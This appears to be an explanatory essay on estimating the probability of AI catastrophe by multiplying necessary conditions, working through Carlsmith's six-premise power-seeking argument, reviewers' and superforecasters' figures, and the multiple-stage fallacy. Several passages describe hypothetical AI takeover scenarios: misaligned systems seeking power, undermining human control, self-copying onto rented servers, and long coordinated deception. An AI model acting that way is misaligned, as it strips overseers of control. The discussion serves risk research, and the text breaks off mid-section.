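# Breaking new AI threats into necessary conditions: methods, errors and expert disagreements

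## Threat models, necessary conditions and the probability rules behind them

Conjunctive decomposition is a way to estimate the probability of an event. The analyst lists conditions that must all hold for the event to occur, estimates the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplies these probabilities. People use the method mostly when they have no past cases to count. An insurer can check a flood risk model against flood records, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can check a model of catastrophic AI risk this way, because the catastrophes have not occurred. The standard example of the method is estimating the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that act against the intentions of their developers or users.

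The simpler option is to estimate one probability for the whole outcome directly. For AI, these estimates vary widely. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compares their answers with those of AI models. The researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Without the most extreme tenth of answers, the range is still 0% to 70%. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

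Long discussion does not seem to close the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of structured argument in 2023 between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. Both groups estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 (roughly, human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects). The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which left them a factor of about 170 apart. In a larger tournament that the institute ran in 2022, the figures that Hadshar reports for extinction from AI by 2100 were closer, at 3% for domain experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. For extinction by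 2030 they were 0.02% and 0.0001%, a factor of 200. The studies word the outcome differently and set different deadlines, which explains some of the difference between their results but not the disagreement between the groups in each study.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He notes that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation, so even a small change in the probability can matter a great deal. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) objects to any numerical estimate of the risk because nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no established field has a track record of predicting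 one. Decomposition is an attempt to break a single estimate into parts that people can inspect and dispute separately.

### Threat models and their parts

A decomposition starts from a threat model, which is a stated account of how a particular harm could come about, including who or what acts, by which steps, and against which defences. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the common threat models at large AI developers concern products that help someone build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and products that automate AI research itself. For catastrophes from misaligned AI, Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, splits the account into a development model (how people come to build a powerful AI system) and a risk model (how that system leads to catastrophe). Shah adds that both halves should use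 the same notion of a powerful system. If "powerful" means "better than most office workers" in the first step and "able to defeat every government" in the third, the probabilities describe different systems, and their product is not the probability of any single scenario.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains a short threat model for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Three factors "would need to be present": the systems have capabilities that could undermine human control, they have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and people deploy them where they have or can gain the access to do harm. The same chapter lists a lack of detailed threat modelling as one of the main gaps in the evidence.

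The three factors are meant as necessary conditions. A necessary condition is something without which the outcome, as defined, cannot happen. Lists of "what would have to go wrong" often mix such conditions with three other kinds of item:

- A sufficient condition guarantees the outcome. Capability is not one, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes explicit, because a system able to undermine control might never do so.
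- A typical step belongs to one way the story could go. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out a sequence that runs from a hazardous process through large-scale spread and failed intervention to a civilisation-scale catastrophe, then to failed recovery and a permanent outcome. They call it illustrative: a real case could skip stages or pass through several together.
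- A contributing factor raises the odds, though the outcome remains possible without it. Sienicki and Sienicki put AI systems that improve their own successors in this class.

Contributing factors need to be handled separately from necessary conditions, as a recent survey shows. In May and June 2026, a panel of experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert put it at 10% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and at 2% if it is slow. These are conditional probabilities because each assumes a particular pace of progress. Someone who accepts both figures, gives rapid progress a 30% chance and treats slow progress as the only alternative would get an overall estimate of 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. Someone who mistook rapid progress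 for a necessary condition would count only the first term, get 3%, and omit almost a third of the risk.

Which conditions are necessary depends on how the outcome is defined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies its three factors only to active loss of control, where systems work to undermine oversight, and not to passive loss of control, where people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own influence fades. A harmful propensity is necessary for the active kind but plausibly not for the passive kind, so an analyst who widens the outcome to cover both has to drop or rewrite that condition. Harmful propensity is also not the same condition as misalignment, because a person could instruct a system to undermine control, and the system would then be doing what that person wanted.

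Companies already reason this way when they test models. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes threat scenarios that each cover "an essential part of the end-to-end pathway" to a catastrophe. The developer then tests whether its model uniquely enables that part. If the part really is essential, a failure there blocks the whole pathway, though other pathways may still be open.

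### The chain rule

The multiplication rests on one rule. Write P(B|A) for the probability of B on the assumption that A is true. By definition it is the share of A's probability in which B also holds:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). Doing the same again with a third event gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

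This is exact even if the events are not independent, as Sienicki and Sienicki also point out about their own version. The events can be taken in any order. An analyst who starts with C and conditions the others on it will get the same product, provided the probabilities are consistent.

Getting from three conditions to the outcome takes one more step. If A, B and C are all necessary for an outcome O, then every case of O is also a case of A, B and C. So

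P(O) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) × P(O|A and B and C)

The last factor is the chance that the outcome follows once every condition holds. If the conditions are jointly sufficient, it equals 1 and the product of the first three factors is the whole probability. If the conditions are necessary but not jointly sufficient, that product is too high. The multiplication rule itself is valid, so a wrong answer must come from a mistake in the list of conditions or in the numbers.

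The rule also helps to locate a disagreement. In the 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, both groups expected AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains to exist by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a probability of 90%, and the median worried participant 88%. If such AI is necessary for the catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe once it exists is about 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12% / 0.90) and 23% for the worried group (20% / 0.88). These figures are rough, since the medians on two questions need not come from the same person. Still, the first condition clearly accounts for almost none of the gap, so more argument about whether powerful AI will arrive this century would not have helped to resolve the disagreement among these 22 people.

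### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and three steps patterned on the loss-of-control model: (A) the systems become capable enough, (B) they have a harmful propensity, and (C) people deploy them where they can do damage. We assume that each step is necessary and that the three are jointly sufficient.

An analyst considers each step separately and gives each a 40% chance. Multiplying gives 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%.

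Now suppose the analyst reached 40% because they were unsure which of two equally likely worlds we live in. Each step has a 70% chance in a careless world, where developers race and cut corners, and a 10% chance in a careful one, so the average is 40%. If the steps are independent within each world, the probability of all three is half of 0.7³ plus half of 0.1³, or 17.2%.

The chain rule gives the same figure if the analyst conditions each probability on the earlier events. Learning that A happened makes the careless world more likely, which raises the probability of B to 62.5%. Learning that B also happened raises the probability of C to 68.8%.

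| | A | B | C | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step judged alone | 40% | 40% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Each step judged given the earlier ones | 40% | 62.5% | 68.8% | 17.2% |

Carelessness here is a shared cause, a fact that makes several steps more likely at once. Because the analyst ignored it, the answer was less than half what it should have been, even though the 40% estimate for each step was right.

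Conditioning can also lower the overall estimate. Suppose that seeing capable, badly behaved systems frightens governments into restricting deployment, so that the probability of C given A and B is only 20%. The product becomes 0.4 × 0.625 × 0.2 = 5%, a little below the figure from multiplying the separate estimates. The formula can't determine whether early steps make later ones easier or provoke a defence, because that is an empirical question.

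In practice, most modellers skip the conditioning. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, found that most current AI risk models assume independence between their parameters and that this assumption "is rarely justified". AI capabilities tend to be correlated. For example, an AI system that is useful for writing malware is probably also useful for hiding it from detection. Modellers assume independence partly because accounting for correlations takes more work as parameters are added. A risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has forty-five. Jackson and colleagues see this as a practical reason to keep risk models small.

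### Several routes to the same outcome

A disjunctive argument holds that any one of several routes would be enough. For two routes the general rule is

P(R1 or R2) = P(R1) + P(R2) − P(R1 and R2)

where the subtraction stops the cases in which both routes occur from counting twice. If the routes are exclusive, so that at most one can happen, the overlap is zero and the probabilities simply add. If they are independent, the easier calculation is to find the chance that every route fails and subtract it from 1:

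P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − P(R1)) × (1 − P(R2)) × …

If three routes to the same outcome each have a 10% probability, the total probability is 30% if the routes are mutually exclusive and 27.1% if they are independent. If they depend on the same circumstances, so that all three happen or none do, the total is 10%. The total is always at least the probability of the most likely route and at most the sum of all the routes' probabilities.

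If several routes share a cause and any one of them is enough, treating them as independent makes the risk look too large. Suppose A, B and C from the worked example were such routes. Assuming independence gives 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4%, but averaging over the careless and careful worlds gives 62.2%. In the original example, where every step had to happen, the same assumption made the risk look too small.

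Most real threat models need both the conjunctive and the disjunctive rule. The forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the mixed form (C1 and C2) or C3, and treats the pure forms as simplifications. It cites a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which multiplies six conditions, as an example of a conjunctive model, and an essay by Nate Soares, who argues that ruin could come in many ways, as an example of a disjunctive one.

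### Whole probabilities and lower bounds

The meaning of a product depends on whether its factors are necessary conditions or typical steps. Suppose the broad condition C in the 17.2% example is replaced with a more specific one, that the system gains access by copying itself onto rented servers, and that this has a 30% chance given A and B. The new product, 0.4 × 0.625 × 0.3 = 7.5%, is the probability of that one scenario. The other 9.7 percentage points cover cases where the system gains access some other way, perhaps because a company grants it. An analyst who reports 7.5% as the risk of the outcome is therefore reporting only a lower bound.

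Sienicki and Sienicki write the probability of a permanent existential outcome as the probability of reaching it along with a specified catastrophe plus the probability of reaching it without one. Leaving out the second term means assuming it is zero. That term would include a slow and permanent loss of human influence. They object for the same reason to formulas that multiply capability, autonomy, access and other factors into a single risk score, since a zero for any factor makes the whole score zero. This is right for a necessary condition but wrong for a factor like continued operation, because a single action by a system that is then switched off can still have lasting effects.

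Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may give lower bounds on risk, because modellers choose a few scenarios from a very large space. Such estimates can still help someone compare two safeguards or find the dominant pathway, but they are a poor basis for declaring a system safe, which requires an upper bound or a worst case. An estimate is also a lower bound only if the numbers for the chosen scenarios are sound. If those numbers are too high, the estimate can exceed the total risk.

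An analyst can test each condition in a decomposition by asking whether the outcome could still happen if that condition were false. If it could, the analyst has to broaden the condition until the outcome requires it, or add a separate branch for the cases left out.

### Two criticisms

The participants in the 2023 study disagreed about theoretical arguments with several steps as well as about AI. The worried group gave such arguments more weight, while the sceptics tended to doubt that they help in forecasting.

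One problem with multiplying the probabilities of many steps is that it makes almost anything look unlikely, because moderate doubts at each step combine into a very low overall probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

The other view is that forecasters should presume an unprecedented event to be improbable and distrust any chain of plausible steps that ends in a high probability. On this view, the historical record already counts against the event, and whoever predicts a break from that record bears the burden of proof.

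## Carlsmith's six premises and the reviewers who filled in different numbers

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith splits the case for an AI takeover into six premises and gives each one a probability. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was deciding how much to prioritize AI in its spending. Twelve reviewers and a panel of superforecasters later gave their own probabilities for the same premises, which left an unusually full record of how people who disagree apply the same decomposition.

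### The premises

The premises rely on two technical terms. The first, "APS system", means an AI system with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. "Advanced capabilities" means that it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. "Agentic planning" means that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. "Strategic awareness" means that this model represents fairly accurately what the system would gain by getting and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

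The other term is "practically PS-misaligned", where PS stands for power-seeking. It describes a system that would seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with its objectives, on some of the inputs it would receive in use. A system that would do so only on inputs it never receives counts as practically PS-aligned. Developers can therefore make a system practically PS-aligned by limiting its capabilities or controlling its circumstances, as well as by fixing its objectives.

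Every premise has a deadline of 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

1. Timelines, 65%. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. Carlsmith took this number from his own forecast of AI progress, which the report does not defend, and he encourages readers with other forecasts to substitute theirs.
2. Incentives, 80%. There are strong incentives to build APS systems. The remaining 20% is mostly for a future in which collections of specialised systems do the work and nobody needs a single system that plans.
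3. Alignment difficulty, 40%. It is much harder to build APS systems that are practically PS-aligned than to build ones that are practically PS-misaligned but still look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith expects full alignment to be very difficult. He is less sure about practical alignment, since ordinary testing should reveal many problems before deployment, and only systems with a fairly specific pattern of incentives would hide them.
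4. High-impact failures, 65%. Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars, or about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Smaller failures ("warning shots") would probably come first, so this premise requires that people failed to respond to them adequately.
5. Disempowerment, 40%. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. A trillion dollars of damage is a long way from that, but a world that has already let things go so far is in poor shape to stop them.
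6. Catastrophe, 95%. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith admits that he has not thought about this premise very much.

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1% (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95), which the report rounds to 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. Using his low and high estimates for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

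In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without publishing new numbers for the premises. With his other original numbers unchanged, raising the timelines premise to 100% would bring the total to only 7.9%, and the same is true of high-impact failures. Only alignment difficulty or disempowerment could have raised the total above 10% alone, and either would have had to go from 40% to about 78%. Otherwise he must have changed several premises or put more weight on scenarios they don't cover.

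### What the report warns about

Carlsmith lists several ways his method could mislead. One is that people may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises are true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. This mistake is easy to make with premise 5, which concerns how well humanity would contain misaligned systems in a world where developers have already deployed them and ignored the warning shots, and the damage has reached a trillion dollars. People who instead picture today's institutions facing the problem for the first time are answering an easier question.

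The number of premises may also affect the result. If people are reluctant to give very high probabilities, each additional premise lowers the overall probability. Someone who answers 80% to everything gets 51% from three premises and 26% from six. To check for this, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%), which again gives about 5%. He also reversed the premises so that each one described a way for things to go well, and got about 95% for avoiding this kind of catastrophe. The agreement between these estimates is weak evidence, because he had grown used to the six premises and was trying to keep his numbers consistent.

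A third problem is that the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. A developer might deploy a misaligned system by accident, even if deploying it did not look attractive. Systems that fall short of the APS definition might also seek power. The early premises are therefore closer to typical steps than to necessary conditions, and Carlsmith accepts that the product of his probabilities is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. He says he would still be much less worried if he learned that one of these premises was false.

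Using fewer premises doesn't fully solve the problem, because readers of a short argument may not notice how many things have to happen. The last premise of the three-premise version, which gets 20%, combines three of them: the trillion-dollar failure, the failure to contain it and the judgement that the result is catastrophic. A direct estimate of the whole outcome hides even more of these steps.

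Carlsmith adds two doubts unrelated to multiplying probabilities. The whole picture seems to him like one very specific way the future could go, and he suspects that such visions are usually wrong. Also, most of his conversations on the subject are with friends and colleagues who are worried about it.

### Twelve reviewers

A public spreadsheet collects the reviewers' answers. Most of the reviewers are philosophers, forecasters or AI safety researchers, and two are anonymous. The "Product" column below shows each reviewer's figures for the premises multiplied together. The last column shows the overall probability each reviewer stated, which they did not have to derive from those figures.

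| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | 77% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
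| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Original report | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 1.7% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
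| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

The highest overall figure is nearly four million times the lowest. Most of that range comes from two numbers given by the philosopher David Thorstad, 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. The report gave 40% for both, which is 400 and 80 times higher, so together the two numbers account for a factor of 32,000. With the report's figures for these two premises, Thorstad's total would be 0.7%, in line with Aschenbrenner's and Garfinkel's. His main objections concern the same two premises. He wanted a more positive argument that AI systems would tend to seek power, and he doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent.

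Among the less extreme reviewers, no single premise explains the spread. Kokotajlo's product is 84 times Aschenbrenner's, but they differ by less than a factor of five on each premise. The largest gaps are on disempowerment (4.75 times) and timelines (3.1 times), and the smaller gaps on the other four premises multiply to nearly six. Several moderate disagreements in the same direction can therefore produce a large disagreement about the product. It's harder to know what to argue about here than in Thorstad's case.

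Similar totals can also conceal opposite views. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both put the overall risk at 2%. Wallace gave APS systems a 10% chance of becoming feasible by 2070, but thought high-impact failures were 95% likely if the earlier premises held. The anonymous reviewer gave 90% and 10% for the same two premises. If both learned that APS systems were certain to be feasible by 2070, Wallace's product would rise to about 17% and the other reviewer's to 2.5%.

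Several reviewers disagreed about warning shots. Aschenbrenner thought it relatively easy to correct misbehaving systems unless capabilities jumped suddenly or the systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. The first anonymous reviewer expected warning shots and the response to them to prevent high-impact failures. Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, saw many ways in which the world might never get suitable warnings, while Soares expected society to respond badly even if it did. Nanda suggested giving warning shots their own premise. This would have helped, because a person's view of how well society learns from accidents is a shared cause that affects their estimates for both premise 4 and premise 5.

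Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but his stated overall probability is 65%. Both figures can be right if about a third of the risk he sees comes from scenarios in which at least one premise is false. Otherwise, some of his premise probabilities are too low to fit his overall estimate. He and Soares both raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern in their reviews, which suggests that Kokotajlo trusted the product less than his overall judgement. Soares and Lifland also objected to listing what catastrophe requires rather than what survival requires.

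The reviewers' numbers are not fully independent of Carlsmith's, because the report they were reviewing already gave an estimate for each premise. Four of the twelve gave the same 80% for incentives as Carlsmith, and Aschenbrenner's figures for premises 2, 3 and 4 all match his. These reviewers may have agreed with him, but people who hadn't seen his estimates might have given a wider range of answers.

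### The superforecasters

A group of superforecasters also reviewed the report. Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to run the review. The forecasters first worked alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. The figures below are medians of the final forecasts.

| Premise | Original report | Superforecasters | Report divided by superforecasters |
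|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 0.7 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 2.6 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 25 |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith did to each of the first three premises: that APS systems will be feasible, that the incentives will be strong and that alignment will be hard. They gave lower probabilities to the last three, by a factor of 8 for disempowerment, 2.6 for high-impact failures and 2.4 for catastrophe. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 50. The superforecasters' higher probabilities on the first three premises halve that, so Carlsmith's overall estimate is about 25 times theirs.

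Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives the chance that misaligned systems will do at least a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 in the way the report describes. The results are close, at 13.5% for the report and 10.4% for the superforecasters. Almost all of the disagreement is about what happens after such a disaster. Carlsmith gives a 38% chance that it ends in existential catastrophe (0.40 × 0.95), while the superforecasters' medians imply 2% (0.05 × 0.40).

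Part of this later gap comes from the question of whether the permanent loss of human control would be an existential catastrophe. The answer depends on what kind of future the AI systems would create and how much that future would be worth. Carlsmith considers this largely a question of philosophy and ethics, and he was less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% on this question with his 95% raises their product from 0.2% to 0.5%, so most of the gap remains.

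The 5% for disempowerment matters most, but the number alone doesn't show which of two explanations is right. The forecasters may have pictured the world after a trillion-dollar AI disaster and concluded that governments would almost certainly regain control. Or they may not have fully assumed that the earlier premises were true, which is the subject of the report's first warning. Good Judgment did ask each forecaster whether multiplying the premise probabilities gave a different answer from estimating the outcome directly, which at least prompted them to compare the two.

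The superforecasters also answered questions outside the six premises. They gave a 40% chance that developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) by 2070, half the 80% they gave for APS systems by the same date. These answers don't contradict each other, because AGI and APS systems are defined differently, but Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a gap. If AGI is built by 2070, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. One forecaster gave a separate set of answers for each of two readings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged the two sets for the spreadsheet because they were distorting the median.

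### Why the medians don't multiply

The superforecasters' median for the whole outcome was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the premises. These figures can differ without any forecaster making a mistake, because the median of a set of products is generally different from the product of the medians.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 90% | 20% | 18% |
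| Second forecaster | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Third forecaster | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 18% |

The median for each of the two steps is 20%, and multiplying the medians gives 4%. But two of the three forecasters think the outcome has an 18% chance, so the median of the three forecasters' products is 18%. Taking the median of each step separately loses the information about who gave which answers.

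Nine of the report's reviewers gave a figure for all six premises. Their median figures were 65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%, which multiply to 9.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's own six figures first and then taking the median gives 3.5%. One low figure is enough to make a reviewer's product low, and different reviewers gave low figures for different premises, so the medians for individual premises don't reflect most of those low figures.

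The gap between 0.2% and 1% may also exist partly because some superforecasters did what Kokotajlo did and gave an overall figure that was not the product of their own probabilities for the premises. We can't tell from the published medians how much of the gap comes from this and how much from the arithmetic of medians. It is safer to have each person multiply their own numbers, then combine the results across people and publish all the answers.

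### Turning the spread into an estimate

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Bates tried to use the spread of answers as evidence about the risk. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using questions adapted from the six premises. Bates assumed that developers build AGI, which removed the timelines premise, and added a premise that nobody deliberately gives the system a catastrophic task. The average answers multiply to 18.7%. When Bates asked the same people for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%.

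Bates next uses a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord applied in 2018 to the puzzle of why humans have found no alien civilisations. For each of the six questions, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplies the six answers together, and repeats the process 5,000 times. Low answers affect the product more than high ones. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give a product of 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% would not raise it. About half of Bates's simulations came out below 3%.

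Bates summarised the simulations in one number using the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Multiplying the odds from all 5,000 simulations, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back to a probability gives 1.6%. Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The same method also put far more weight on low-risk worlds than on high-risk ones when it was run on the figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers.

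Readers objected that the 1.6% figure is a geometric mean of odds, which is the wrong kind of average for this purpose. If there is an even chance that we live in a world with a 1% risk or one with a 49% risk, the probability of catastrophe is 25%, the ordinary average, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. The overall probability from the simulations must be higher than 1.6%, because the risk was 50% or more in about 5% of them, and those cases alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points. The ordinary average of the simulations was 9.65%.

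Bates accepted that people could reasonably prefer the ordinary average, but replied that the spread matters more than any single summary of it. Suppose a homeowner hears that houses in the area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year, and then that one bad electrician wired some of them. The homeowner's own house has a 50% risk if that electrician wired it and a 1% risk if not. The two risks call for different precautions, so the homeowner should first find out who did the wiring. For the same reason, Bates recommends spending more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world.

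The analogy works only if differences between respondents correspond to differences between possible worlds, and they may not. One person could think survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. Another could think alignment will be either very easy or very hard, with equal probability. Both would answer 50%, though only the second believes there is a hidden fact to discover. When people disagree, some of them must be wrong, but their disagreement doesn't show how risk varies across the worlds we might be in.

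The sampling also combines answers from different people, which treats the premises as independent. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Someone who thinks alignment is hard may, for the same reasons, also think that misaligned systems are difficult to contain. Random sampling loses this correlation because it pairs each of those answers with other people's.

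Merging the six premises into four barely changed the geometric mean, which is a point in the method's favour, but the results depend heavily on a few other choices. The claim that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3% failed in both alternative analyses, one limited to the 14 respondents who called themselves full or marginal experts and the other based on the reviewers' figures. In each, only 35–40% of simulations fell below 3%. When Bates trimmed the most extreme answers to each question, the headline figure rose to about 7%.

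Bates described the survey respondents as consistent because their average answers multiply to 18.7%, close to the average direct answer of 23.2%. Multiplying each person's answers first and then averaging the products in the same way gives about 2.3%, about a tenth of the direct figure. The comparison is rough, because some people skipped questions and a few very low products pull this average down a lot. It still suggests that some respondents would not have recognised the product of their own answers as their view. The essay also treats the six premises as fixed, so it leaves out uncertainty about whether they are the right ones.

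### What changed afterwards

The superforecasters' review changed Carlsmith's view only slightly. He wrote that he had become somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but he had found little in their written arguments to persuade him, and he wasn't sure how much to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers than his. In November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, he put the probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits. This estimate has no deadline and isn't broken down into premises, so it's not directly comparable with the 5% or the 10%, but it gives no sign that he has moved closer to the superforecasters.

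The 22 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study also ended about as far apart as they began, so the failure to agree is not unique to the six premises. Carlsmith's decomposition did show where he and the superforecasters disagreed. Their overall estimate was 1% to his 5%, yet they thought advanced AI was more likely to arrive and alignment would be harder than he did, and they nearly matched him on the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. The argument worth having with them is about whether people could regain control after such a disaster.

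The benefit was smaller for the twelve reviewers. The spreadsheet isolates Thorstad's two extreme answers and separates Wallace from the anonymous reviewer with the same total. For most of the others, it shows moderate differences spread over several premises. Many of these premises depend on how well society would respond to warnings, but none of the six is directly about that. To persuade another reviewer, one would have to argue about society's response first, and then work out how the answer changes each number.

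## The multiple-stage fallacy and the replies to it

Kokotajlo and Soares both suspected that multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises would give too low a number. Yudkowsky had made the same criticism of the method in general in March 2016, five years before Carlsmith's report, with an election forecast as his main example.

### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through: the early free-for-all, closer scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of enough delegates, and the convention. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, for an overall chance of 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

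By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. At 50% for each of the last two, he had a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, put his chance at 74%. That price implied something like a 90% chance of collecting the delegates and then an 80% chance at the convention. Yudkowsky thought a low estimate in August 2015 might have been reasonable, since Trump's rise surprised many people, but he objected to the reasoning that put the last two stages at 50% each.

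Correcting only those two stages would not have changed the forecast much. With 74% for the pair and 50% for each of the other four, the total is 4.6%. But modest changes to every stage have a larger combined effect. With 63% for each of the first four and 86% for each of the last two, the total is 12%. The market price is also an imperfect guide to what Silver should have assumed in August, because by March bettors knew much more than that Trump had passed four stages.

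Silver explained the mistake differently. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that Silver thought the biggest problem was that he had no statistical model and had turned "subjective odds" into percentages. He thought the modern nomination process, which dates only from 1972, had too little history to build a model on. In early January he still gave Trump only a 12% or 13% chance. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Wang (2016), a rival election forecaster, agreed about the missing model and added that the polls had pointed to Trump for a long time. Wang was also unimpressed by Silver's later view that the right starting estimate was 10–12%. He thought that range was high enough to make the mistake less embarrassing while still low enough to be credible.

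If Silver and Wang are right, the six stages may have done little harm, because a forecaster who already thinks a candidate has almost no chance can express that view by giving each of six stages a 50% chance. A single outcome can't settle which explanation is correct, because events with a 2% probability sometimes happen, and a forecaster who had said 12% would also have expected Trump to lose.

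### Yudkowsky's charge

In Yudkowsky's account, the multiple-stage fallacy usually involves three errors, each of which tends to make the product of the stage probabilities too small. People don't condition the later stages on the earlier ones, or don't do so enough. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also give each stage a middling probability, so a long enough list will make anything look unlikely. He adds that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages. He advises avoiding this style of reasoning altogether.

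### Conditioning too little

The first error can be large when the steps share a cause. Suppose an outcome needs five steps, and there is a 30% chance that the world is favourable to it. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if the world is favourable and a 30% chance if it is not. In either case, the steps are independent of each other.

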